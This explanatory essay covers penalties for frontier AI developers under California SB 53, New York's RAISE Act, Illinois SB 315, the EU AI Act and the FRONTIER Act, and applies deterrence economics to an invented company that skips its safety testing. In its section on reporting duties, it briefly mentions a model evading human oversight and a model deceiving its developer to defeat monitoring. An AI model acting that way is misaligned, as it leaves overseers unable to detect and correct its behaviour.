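# Penalties for noncompliant frontier AI development, and whether taking away the gains deters developers

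## What are penalties for AI developers, and what are they for?

Penalties for AI developers are payments and orders that a government or court can impose on a company for how it builds, tests or releases an AI system. Regulators have used such penalties for decades against polluters, careless employers and dishonest traders. Legislators have recently begun to extend them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One dispute is whether a penalty that only takes away what a company earned by breaking a safety rule is large enough to deter developers.

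Frontier developers are few because their models are expensive. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that five to ten American firms make them. Laws need a more precise test than "most capable", and they commonly use computing power. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes both the original training run and later training that refines the model. Most of the law's duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

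A company below this threshold can't be penalized, because it has no duty to break. Ball and Ramakrishnan think computing power is a poor proxy for danger. Their example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in an earlier California bill. They would rather choose which companies to regulate by a feature of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research. SB 53 does have a revenue test, but it applies only to companies that also meet the computing threshold, so it would not by itself cover the developer of a small, capable model.

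### Where in a model's life a violation can occur

A developer can break a rule long before it releases a model to the public. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers learned in training that someone would need to steal the model. A developer that has promised to keep those weights on isolated servers would violate the law if, during training, its engineers copied them to the ordinary office network to save time.

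Next, staff test the model for dangerous abilities, and they may also use it inside the company, for instance to write software. The framework must describe how the developer reviews the risks before it uses a model extensively in-house, including the risk that the model evades human oversight. A developer that skips its own review and gives a new model control over internal systems has broken the rule, even if it never sells the model.

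Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a model's intended uses by the day it releases the model, and a large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments. Selling access to the model without publishing the report is a violation. Sharing the model with outside evaluators does not count as release, so it does not require a report.

Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer that discovers this behaviour in March and doesn't report it until June has violated the reporting duty, even if it fixed the model in the meantime.

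A rule that applies only on release would miss the copied weights and the skipped internal review. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) treats creating a model and disseminating it as separate activities for a government to license. The stage at which a developer breaks a rule also affects which gains a penalty can take away, because releasing a model early brings in sales, while a shortcut in training mostly saves time.

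### Six sanctions applied to one case

Halden, an invented company, has a framework that commits it to test each new model for eight weeks before release to see whether the model can carry out a cyberattack on its own. Three weeks into one test, a competitor announces a launch. Halden releases its model the same day, five weeks early, and tells customers that testing is complete.

The head start brings Halden $40 million in profit that it would not have made by waiting. A hospital group pays $2 million for access because it believes the statement about testing. A criminal then uses the model to break into a logistics firm, which loses $6 million. The rest of the test would have exposed the ability that the criminal used.

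Under a law like SB 53, Halden's duty to finish the test comes from its own framework, because the statute doesn't prescribe a particular test. The false statement about compliance would be a second violation. A court that had every available power could make six different orders.

| Sanction | What Halden must do | What fixes the size |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | Pay the state $3 million for breaking the rule, without a criminal conviction | The statute, often with a cap |
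| Disgorgement | Give up the $40 million profit from the early release | Halden's gain |
| Restitution | Return $2 million to the hospital group | What Halden took from that customer |
| Damages | Pay the logistics firm $6 million | The victim's loss |
| Injunction | Withdraw the model until the test ends, and release no later model before its test | No sum; the court describes the conduct |
| Model deletion | Destroy the trained model and all copies | No sum; the cost is whatever the model was worth |

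The civil penalty and disgorgement both take money from Halden, but their amounts are determined differently. The legislature set the penalty before anyone knew what five weeks would be worth, whereas the $40 million in disgorgement has to be calculated from Halden's accounts. Damages depend on the victim's loss.

In *Sripetch v. SEC*, decided in June 2026, the US Supreme Court held unanimously that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of securities markets, can obtain disgorgement without proving that investors lost money (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*). The ruling concerns securities law and gives no one power over AI companies, but its distinction between gain and loss also applies to the Halden example. If no criminal had misused Halden's model, damages would be zero, but the company's profit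 would still be $40 million.

The legal labels don't always match those in the table. Morgan Lewis' *A Unanimous Supreme Court Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers* (2026) notes that in 2017 the Supreme Court classed the SEC's disgorgement as a "penalty" under a five-year limit on bringing claims. An order can therefore be disgorgement in how its amount is calculated and still count as a penalty for some legal purposes.

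Restitution is easy to confuse with disgorgement because both are based on what the company received, but restitution returns money to whoever it came from. Most of Halden's customers were content with the product they got, so they have little to reclaim, and restitution alone would leave Halden with nearly all of the $40 million. The two can also overlap, since part of the hospital group's $2 million is presumably included in Halden's profit. A court that ordered both would have to avoid taking that part twice.

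Model deletion is also called algorithmic disgorgement, which is a little misleading because what the company loses has no fixed relation to what it gained. Halden, for example, would lose the whole model after gaining five weeks.

A plaintiff can ask for several of these orders at once. California's November 2026 complaint against OpenAI seeks an injunction, restitution, disgorgement and civil penalties, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on the complaint.

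### Penalties before harm and liability after it

To impose a civil penalty on Halden, the state only has to show that the company skipped five weeks of testing. The penalty would apply even if the break-in at the logistics firm had never happened. A court can award damages only if a victim suffered a loss that is linked to what Halden did.

Two California bills fall on opposite sides of this line. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety plans and given developers a duty to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the attorney general could have sought damages when a breach of that duty caused such a harm. SB 53 penalizes developers for failing to produce required documents, failing to report incidents, making false statements or violating their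 own frameworks, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a review of proposals to build obedience to the law into AI systems, groups civil penalties with damages claims, because both follow an unlawful act, and contrasts them with certification that a developer must obtain before deploying a system. This division is fair, since a penalty for a skipped test comes after the breach even if it comes before any harm, whereas a certification rule would have stopped Halden's release. The proposals under review favour certification in high-risk settings, on the ground that sanctions after the fact are often inadequate where violations are hard to detect or legal immunities block redress.

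Economists have a standard way to choose between liability after an accident and safety rules before it. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the full harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The paper is about accidents in general, so applying it to frontier AI is an inference.

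One reason to prefer liability over regulation is that Halden understands its model better than any regulator does, so it makes sense to let Halden choose its own precautions and make it pay if they fail. Liability also costs less to run, because courts act only after something goes wrong, while a regulator has to watch every developer all the time.

One reason to favor rules is that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The harm could be greater than that, and once it exceeds everything a company owns, the company can't be made to pay more for causing more harm. Another reason is that a developer may escape suit, since the victim of a cyberattack, for example, may never learn which model the attacker used.

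A legislature need not choose between rules and liability. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally better for society than using either alone. Rules fall short because the regulator lacks perfect information, and liability falls short because some injurers are never sued or cannot pay. In a working paper comparing the two approaches, Shavell (1983) concluded that direct constraints should play an important part in controlling activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. If frontier AI is as hazardous as SB 53's definition supposes, it belongs with those activities. The penalty for breaking a rule then matters in its own right, because it may be all that enforces the rule until somebody is hurt.

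### What a sanction is meant to achieve

The fullest official list of aims for penalties comes from outside AI. Macrory (2006), in *Regulatory Justice*, reviewed the sanctions available to 56 national regulators and 468 local authorities for the British government. He concluded that a sanction should aim to change the offender's behaviour, remove any financial gain from the breach, restore the harm where appropriate, and deter future breaches. It should also suit the particular offender and be proportionate to the offence.

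A single sanction rarely does all of this, as the Halden example shows. Damages of $6 million would fully compensate the logistics firm but leave Halden $34 million ahead. An injunction would stop the conduct but let Halden keep the whole $40 million. Disgorgement would remove the profit, but it would not compensate the logistics firm if the money went to the public treasury. The $3 million civil penalty would formally express the state's disapproval, but Halden would still be $37 million better off than if it had finished the test.

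Another weakness of compensation as an aim is that there may be no measurable loss to repair. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, told Macrory that not every sanction can include repair, partly because it is sometimes impossible to put a figure on what an identifiable person lost. He accepted the point, and the words "where appropriate" reflect it. This difficulty may be the norm with frontier AI. If the criminal had never come along, Halden would still have exposed many people to a risk, but the logistics firm would have had no loss to claim for.

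That makes removing the gain more important. Macrory observed that some firms calculate that they can make or save money by breaking a rule, and expect to keep part of it even if a court fines them. He proposed a "profit order", which would let a criminal court take the profit on top of any fine. He also conceded that the gain is sometimes difficult to determine, and that in some areas of regulation there may be no identifiable profit.

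His report contains two different standards. One is that a sanction should eliminate the gain. The other is that a breach should leave the violator worse off than firms that complied on time. Taking exactly $40 million from Halden would meet the first standard but not the second, because Halden would end up where it would have been had it waited five weeks. To be worse off than a competitor that waited, it would have to lose something more.

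Disgorgement, by definition, takes away only the gain from a violation. If a developer that breaks a safety rule loses nothing more, does it have any reason to comply?

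## What fines can frontier developers face?

Apart from having a court take back their gains, developers who break AI safety laws mainly face civil penalties, which legislatures cap in advance. Four laws now set maximum penalties for the companies that build the most capable models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act. Article 101 of the EU law provides for fines on companies that supply general-purpose models.

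| Law | Conduct covered | Cap | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Failing to publish or send a required document; making a false statement about risk or compliance; failing to report an incident; breaking the developer's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, through the courts | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same as California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general, through the courts | 1 January 2027 |
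| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California, plus failing to have an independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general, through the courts | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models; withholding documents or giving misleading information; ignoring a measure that the European Commission requests; refusing access for an evaluation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | August 2026 |

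The state laws are similar. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* contains SB 53's penalty clause, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1427. Violations* (2026) repeats its list of punishable conduct almost word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an item to the list because Illinois was the first state to require outside safety audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

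The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but a large developer doesn't have to adopt a framework or hire an auditor until January 2028. During the first year, the state could penalize a developer for a missing release report or an unreported incident, but probably not for ignoring its own safety plan.

In each state, the attorney general has to sue for a fine, and the amount depends on how severe the violation was. Private citizens can't sue for these penalties. The European Commission can impose a fine without going to court first. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it sends the company its preliminary findings, hears the company's reply and then decides. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. To impose one, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The state penalty clauses have no such condition, although Illinois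 excuses a false statement that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

None of these clauses lists the developer's gain as a factor in setting the fine. The states base the fine on severity, and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. A judge could treat a very profitable violation as severe, but the text doesn't require it, and the cap would still apply.

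New York and Illinois can't fine anyone yet because their laws have not taken effect. California and the Commission can already fine developers, but neither appears to have announced a fine under these powers as of early December 2026. In preparation, New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and the state has opened its portal for the law.

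### What counts as one violation

Where a law caps the fine per violation, the maximum total depends on how a court counts violations. California's penalty clause doesn't define "violation", and it doesn't make each day of a breach count separately. A developer that fails to publish one required report has presumably committed one violation, but breaches of a safety framework are harder to count. If engineers copied the weights of three unreleased models to an insecure network, against the company's framework, and left them there for 30 days, a court could find one violation, three (one per model), or 90 (one per model per day). The maximum penalty could therefore be anywhere from $1 million to $90 million.

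The interpretation that fines accrue daily is probably the weakest, at least in New York and Illinois. Both states separately require large developers to file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lets a state office charge $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file the statement or to correct false information in it, and Illinois uses the same rate. Legislators in both states included a daily penalty in this rule but not in the main penalty clause, and courts often treat a difference like that as deliberate.

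Halden, the invented company that released its model five weeks early, broke its own framework and then told customers that testing was complete. If a court counted two violations, Halden would owe at most $2 million in California. The $3 million civil penalty in the earlier example would require a third violation.

In New York and Illinois, Halden's maximum fine depends on what "subsequent" means. If the false statement counts as a subsequent violation because it came after the early release, the maximum is $4 million. If a violation is subsequent only when the company has lost an earlier case, both breaches fall under the $1 million cap and the maximum is $2 million. Neither penalty clause settles the point. Halden gained $40 million, far more than either maximum.

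The number of breaches matters less under Article 101, because it caps fines at a share of the company's turnover and the text doesn't set that cap per breach. A longer breach can bring a higher fine, but only up to the cap. The Commission could presumably fine the same company again in a later decision about different conduct.

The state penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers, those above the $500 million revenue threshold. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its release report or to report a critical safety incident breaks the law, but the attorney general can't collect this penalty from it. A young company with billions from investors and few customers could be in this position even if its model is as capable as its competitors'.

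### How much a capped fine takes from a developer

California and New York both considered much higher caps. A list of changes to SB 53 from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee includes a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut both caps by nine-tenths. The cap for a first violation had been $10 million and is now $1 million, and the cap for later ones fell from $30 million to $3 million.

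Opinions differ on whether fines of this size deter developers. Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill*, written when the bill still allowed fines of $30 million, credited it with "meaningful deterrent power". Illinois later adopted New York's reduced figures. At the signing ceremony for the Illinois law, the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" and called the law a beginning, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

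The caps are small relative to large developers' revenue, which makes Raoul's doubt understandable. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. If that unconfirmed figure is right, the company takes in $1 million about every seven and a half minutes and $3 million in less than 23 minutes. A developer just above the $500 million threshold would need about seventeen and a half hours to take in $1 million. The fixed cap is therefore smallest, relative to revenue, for the largest companies. A developer that is losing money may feel a fine more than these comparisons suggest, but $1 million would still be a very small part of its budget.

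A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about eleven days of revenue for any company. For example, the maximum would be $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, and $2.1 billion for one with a turnover of $70 billion. The €15 million alternative matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% is the larger amount for bigger companies. The Commission has to keep its fines proportionate, so a company that was late with one document should expect to pay much less than the maximum.

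### Other ways to set a cap

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, based its main penalty on the cost of the computing power used to train a model. If a violation caused injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and up to 30% for a later one. The bill valued the computing power at average market prices for cloud services, so a developer couldn't have lowered its maximum penalty by negotiating a discount. If the computing power cost $1 billion at those prices, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million.

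This method works even for a company that has no revenue, and it makes the penalty larger for the most expensive projects. But it has the same weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan saw in computing thresholds. A company that learned to train an equally dangerous model for a tenth of the cost would face only a tenth of the maximum penalty. Training cost is also a poor measure of what a company gains from a violation. Halden's head start could have been worth $40 million whether its model cost $50 million or $500 million to train.

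Fines can also be charged by the day, as New York lawmakers proposed in November 2026 in a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0. According to the payments news outlet PYMNTS, the bill would set fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days. At the maximum rates, fines would pass New York's original caps of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones on the eleventh day. The bill would also extend the law to developers that spend more than $1 billion on models within a three-year period, even if their sales are small.

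The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set a minimum daily fine instead of a maximum. It would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a government testing program, and would fine those that deployed a system without doing so at least $1 million a day. The minimum would prevent courts from imposing only a token fine.

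The methods give very different fines for the same conduct. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $20 billion has trained a model using $1 billion worth of computing power. Its first breach lasts 35 days and falls under all these provisions.

| How the law sets the cap | Example | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum per violation | SB 53 | $1 million |
| Fixed sum per day | RAISE Act 2.0 | $35 million |
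| Share of training cost | SB 1047 | $100 million |
| Share of turnover | Article 101 | $600 million |

This ranking depends on the numbers. The daily fine would exceed the fine based on training cost if the breach lasted more than 100 days, and the fine based on turnover if it lasted more than 600.

Daily fines suit some violations better than others. A developer that hasn't published a required report remains in breach until it publishes, so a fine that grows each day gives it a reason to hurry. But no later test can make up for the one Halden should have finished before release. If a court decided that the violation continued through all five weeks of missing testing, the maximum fine at $1 million a day would be $35 million, still $5 million less than Halden earned. But a court might instead decide that the violation happened once, on the day of the release, which would make the maximum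 $1 million. Lawmakers could avoid this uncertainty by specifying in the statute when a skipped test stops being a violation.

### Penalties in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte dated July 2026, would put frontier AI under the Department of Commerce. It would set fines at three levels and use daily penalties.

The lowest fine is $10,000 a day, for a large developer that operates a frontier model without a current registration, gives false information in its registration, or doesn't pay the fee. This is ten times the rate in New York and Illinois.

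The middle level is up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate one. It applies to duties that the state laws also impose, such as following a safety framework, publishing a report with each release and reporting critical incidents. Any frontier developer that breaks one of these duties can be fined, whereas the state penalties apply only to large ones. Unlike the state laws, the bill measures size mainly by spending. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it spent at least $1 billion on AI development and took in more than $50 million, so a company with modest sales could face the full set of duties.

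The bill is narrower than the state laws on false statements because it covers only statements in particular documents. A developer may not knowingly mislead in the report it must publish with a model. Besides the penalty for false registration details, the largest developers could be fined for material misrepresentations in the report they must file after an outside assessment. The bill would not cover Halden's assurance to its customers unless the company had repeated it in one of these documents.

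Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. They would owe up to $1 million a day for failing to hire one, refusing it access or not responding to its reports. Most of these duties are procedural. A developer would have to describe what it has done or will do about each recommended correction, but the bill sets no direct fine for rejecting one. The bill does allow for regulations on when corrections are mandatory.

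The highest fines would be for disobeying an emergency order. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A developer that violated the order would owe up to $10 million a day. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, so a developer that ignored one for its full term could owe $450 million. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. The order would also bind affiliates and successors, so a developer couldn't avoid it by moving the model to a sister company. A person who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

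Under these rates, a developer pays ten times as much per day for disobeying a government order as for breaking the safety rules. If Halden had built a dangerous model and skipped its tests, it would face the $1 million rate until the Secretary discovered the danger and issued an order. The $10 million rate would apply only if Halden disobeyed that order.

### What federal preemption would do to state fines

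The FRONTIER Act would also preempt state law by barring states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois would therefore lose the power to fine developers for most of the violations they can currently penalize.

It is uncertain how much state law would survive the bill. Its ban on enforcing state laws in the three areas it covers suggests that existing laws would be preempted too, but the bill doesn't define "new", and California could argue that SB 53's obligations aren't new because the law was already in force. A state could also argue that the duty to follow a safety framework is separate from the duty to disclose one and falls outside all three areas. A developer would reply that the framework requirement is a single scheme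 and that Congress meant to replace it. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers.

Illinois law allows the state to designate a federal standard that is at least as strict as its own on incident reporting and audits. A developer can then choose to comply with the federal standard, and failing to meet it violates Illinois law. So if Congress passed safety rules without preempting the states, Illinois could fine a developer for breaking a federal rule, up to the caps in its own law.

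States could still seek fines if federal law preempted their own. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general who opted in to receive developers' reports could sue for the federal penalty of up to $1 million a day. For a long violation, California could seek more under the federal law than under its own law, SB 53. If the violation in the worked example above had lasted the same 35 days, the state could ask for up to $35 million under the federal law, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if a court counted one violation.

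However, the state would lose control of the case if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. The state's lawsuit would stop, and it could resume only if a court dismissed the federal claims without a binding decision on the merits. The federal government could sue first and ask for much less than the $35 million a state wanted. Only the US attorney general could pursue the $10 million penalty for defying an emergency order.

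## How large must a penalty be to deter?

Disgorgement takes the gain only from violators that the state catches. A developer that breaks a rule has some chance of keeping its gain, so a penalty must exceed the gain to deter. How much larger it must be depends on the chance of punishment.

The standard way to work out how large a penalty must be comes from a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if it brings more expected utility (roughly, satisfaction averaged over the possible outcomes) than any other use of the same time and resources. On his account, offenders have the same basic motivation as other people, and they offend because their benefits and costs differ.

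For a company that cares only about expected profit, the condition is short. Let G be the gain from the violation and F the total that the company pays if the state punishes it, including any disgorgement. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that the state both finds the violation and punishes it. The company keeps G with probability 1 − p, and ends up with G − F with probability p. On average, the violation brings it

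(1 − p)G + p(G − F) = G − pF.

The violation pays whenever G is larger than pF, which is the expected penalty. To deter the company, the penalty must therefore satisfy

F ≥ G/p.

The factor 1/p is called the multiplier. If the state punishes half of all violations, the penalty must be at least twice the gain.

### A violation worth $400 million

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer much larger than Halden gains $400 million by releasing a model early, and that the state punishes one such violation in four. Disgorgement alone would cost the developer $100 million in expectation, leaving it an expected gain of $300 million. Deterrence requires a total penalty of $400 million divided by 1/4, or $1.6 billion. At that figure, the developer has a three in four chance of keeping $400 million and a one in four chance of ending up $1.2 billion worse off, so its expected gain is zero.

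If a developer gains G from noncompliance and is caught with probability p, disgorgement alone leaves an expected profit of (1 − p)G. Noncompliance is therefore profitable on average unless detection is certain, and even then the developer is indifferent between complying and not complying.

| Penalty for the $400 million violation | Total the developer pays | Expected penalty when p = 1/4 | Lowest p that removes the expected profit |
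|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million cap | $1 million | $0.25 million | None is high enough |
| Disgorgement alone | $400 million | $100 million | 100% |
| Disgorgement plus $1 million | $401 million | $100.25 million | 99.8% |
| $600 million cap | $600 million | $150 million | 67% |
| Disgorgement plus $600 million | $1 billion | $250 million | 40% |
| Four times the gain | $1.6 billion | $400 million | 25% |

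California's $1 million cap can't deter this violation at any detection probability, because the developer would still keep $399 million if the state caught every violator. The $600 million cap, which is 3% of a $20 billion turnover, would be enough only if the European Commission punished at least two violations in three and always imposed the maximum. But if Halden had a turnover of $20 billion, a $600 million fine would outweigh its smaller gain of $40 million at any detection probability above about 7%.

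A company may also lose customers when the public learns of a violation, and that loss adds to the penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes it in an analysis of India's data-protection penalties. In its hypothetical example, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum penalty is 2.5 billion, and reputational damage costs another 1 billion. If there is a 15% chance of a breach that the regulator detects and punishes, ignoring the rule has an expected cost of 525 million rupees. The company would comply at any probability above 2.9%, so the analysis treats detection as the real constraint, rather than the size of the fine.

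That conclusion depends on a maximum penalty 25 times the cost of complying. California's maximum penalty is one four-hundredth of the gain in the example above, so better detection alone would add almost no deterrence. With a one-in-four chance of detection, a developer that was caught would also have to suffer a reputational loss of $1.599 billion for the expected loss to equal the gain.

Real companies don't weigh risks exactly according to the formula. Becker showed that raising the fine has more effect than raising the chance of detection by the same percentage if the offender dislikes risk, and less effect if the offender likes it. A cautious board might therefore comply at a penalty well below $1.6 billion. Craswell (1999) notes in *Deterrence and Damages* that the company's own estimate of the probability of punishment also matters. A developer that puts its chance of punishment at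 one in ten won't comply if the penalty is below $4 billion, whatever the true chance is.

In principle, a state could impose the same expected penalty of $400 million with a $1.6 billion fine and a one-in-four chance of detection, or with a $4 billion fine and a one-in-ten chance. The second option needs fewer investigators. In *Law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) credit Becker with the result that the best fine is therefore the highest possible one. But Becker also noted that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe. If doubling a fine halves the chance of a conviction, the expected penalty doesn't change.

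*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) presents an economic model with a similar structure. It studies distillation, in which a company trains its AI model on the outputs of a competitor's. The paper finds that a finite penalty can stop distillation completely if detection is reliable. In one version, the chance of detecting the smallest amount of copying appears in the denominator of part of the formula for the required penalty, as p does in G/p. The penalties that stop distillation also leave users worse off.

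### Harm or gain as the base

The condition F ≥ G/p gives the smallest penalty that stops a violation. Whether the law should try to stop every violation is a separate question, and economists often base the penalty on the harm rather than the gain. In their survey, Polinsky and Shavell say that if the detection probability is fixed, the best fine is the harm divided by p. A company facing that fine breaks the rule only if its gain exceeds the harm.

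Suppose the only harm from Halden's early release is the logistics firm's $6 million loss, and the probability of detection is one in four. The harm-based fine is then $24 million, and the expected penalty is $6 million. Halden gains $40 million from releasing the model early, so it expects to keep $34 million and goes ahead. On the economists' view this is the right result, because the gain exceeds the harm. But this assumes that Halden's entire gain is a benefit to society, when some of it presumably consists of sales taken from competitors.

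A gain-based penalty is meant to stop the conduct altogether. The first rule of punishment for the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whom Becker quotes, was that the penalty must outweigh the advantage of the offence. Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko, writing on punitive damages, associate "optimal deterrence" with making the violator pay for the harm and "absolute deterrence" with taking away the gain. In *Due Process and Punitive Damages*, Hylton (2007) would base the penalty on harm for ordinary accidents and remove at least the whole gain when the conduct is malicious.

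If a violation always does more harm than good, gain-based and harm-based penalties both aim to prevent it entirely. The choice between them then depends on how court errors affect deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, imagine a person who gains $1,000 from a harmful act. If the court would estimate the gain at $950 and take that sum, the person would come out $50 ahead and so would commit the act, whether the harm was $2,000 or $200,000. A harm-based penalty would still deter despite a much larger error, since a court that valued a $200,000 harm at $100,000 would charge far more than the $1,000 gain.

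They illustrate this with a million people whose gains and harms both range from $1 to $100. When the court's estimates are wrong by up to $1, gain-based penalties reduce total welfare by 32% from the best possible level, while harm-based penalties reduce it by less than 1%. Even when the court's estimate of harm is wrong by up to $25, the loss from harm-based penalties is only 4%. The example assumes that people know in advance what error the court will make. This is plausible for a developer, which knows its own accounts better than a regulator does and can often tell when an estimate will be too low.

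The multiplier doesn't correct for an undervalued gain. If a regulator values the $400 million gain at $380 million and multiplies by four, the penalty is $1.52 billion. With a one-in-four chance of punishment, its expected cost is $380 million, which leaves the developer $20 million ahead. Overestimating the chance of punishment also makes the penalty too small. Even if the regulator values the gain correctly and sets the penalty at $1.6 billion, the expected cost is only $320 million if the real chance is one in five.

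Polinsky and Shavell suggest adding a margin to the estimated gain so that the penalty still deters if the estimate is slightly low. A 10% margin on the $380 million estimate would raise the expected penalty to $418 million, enough to deter. The margin has to be larger when the estimate is poor, and a regulator may have little evidence of what a few weeks' head start was worth.

### Rules against harm that may never occur

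The argument for harm-based penalties assumes that a court can estimate harm at least roughly. With catastrophic risk, even the order of magnitude may be in doubt. Suppose a developer would gain $400 million by skipping a test, and skipping it raises the chance of a $100 billion disaster. If the chance rises by 1 in 100, the expected harm is $1 billion, and a penalty of that size deters the developer. If it rises by 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $100 million, and the penalty is too small to deter. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against.

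A court could avoid the estimate by waiting to see whether the disaster happens. In their survey, Polinsky and Shavell compare penalizing a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with penalizing it only after the tank ruptures. Either can work in principle, but a penalty for the act can be much smaller than a penalty for the harm, so the company is more likely to be able to pay it.

Waiting for harm weakens a gain-based penalty even more. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an act gains $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 in harm. If a court takes the gain only when harm occurs, the expected penalty is $50, so the act is still profitable. With a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, a court that waited to take the developer's $400 million gain would impose an expected penalty of only $4 million, even with perfect detection.

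For a rule against catastrophic risk, the penalty should attach to the violation itself. The developer's gain is probably a better starting point than the expected harm, increased by a generous margin and a multiplier. A legislature that requires a safety test before release has already decided that untested releases shouldn't happen, so the main advantage of a harm-based penalty, that it lets valuable conduct continue, matters little here. The developer's accounts also contain some evidence of the gain, whereas the expected harm may be little more than a guess. If a credible estimate of the harm is higher than the gain, a court could use that estimate instead, since it would deter at least as strongly.

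### Excessive caution under vague rules

Large penalties can deter conduct that the law is not meant to stop. In an example from Hylton, a business earns $1,000 from each transaction and risks causing a $100 injury. Spending $20 on precautions cuts the chance of injury from 75% to 25%. If the business must pay $100 for each injury, it takes the precautions, because spending $20 saves $50 in expected payments. If it must pay $4,000 for each injury, its expected payments are $1,000 per transaction even with the precautions, and it has no reason to stay in business.

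The business in this example pays for every injury, however careful it was, but a developer can avoid the penalty for skipping a test by finishing the test. Craswell explains that when a rule is clear and courts apply it without error, a penalty above the minimum needed for compliance does no harm, and the penalty could in theory be infinite. When courts make errors, each increase in the penalty pushes even careful companies to be more cautious.

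Court errors also weaken deterrence, because a company gains less from complying if it might be penalized anyway. Suppose the state investigates one company in four and, among those investigated, courts wrongly clear 10% of violators and penalize 10% of compliant companies. By the method in Polinsky and Shavell's survey, the penalty needed to deter the $400 million violation rises from $1.6 billion to $2 billion. A developer that obeyed the rule would then face an expected penalty of $50 million. It might spend heavily on precautions of little value to look safer, or give up a useful project.

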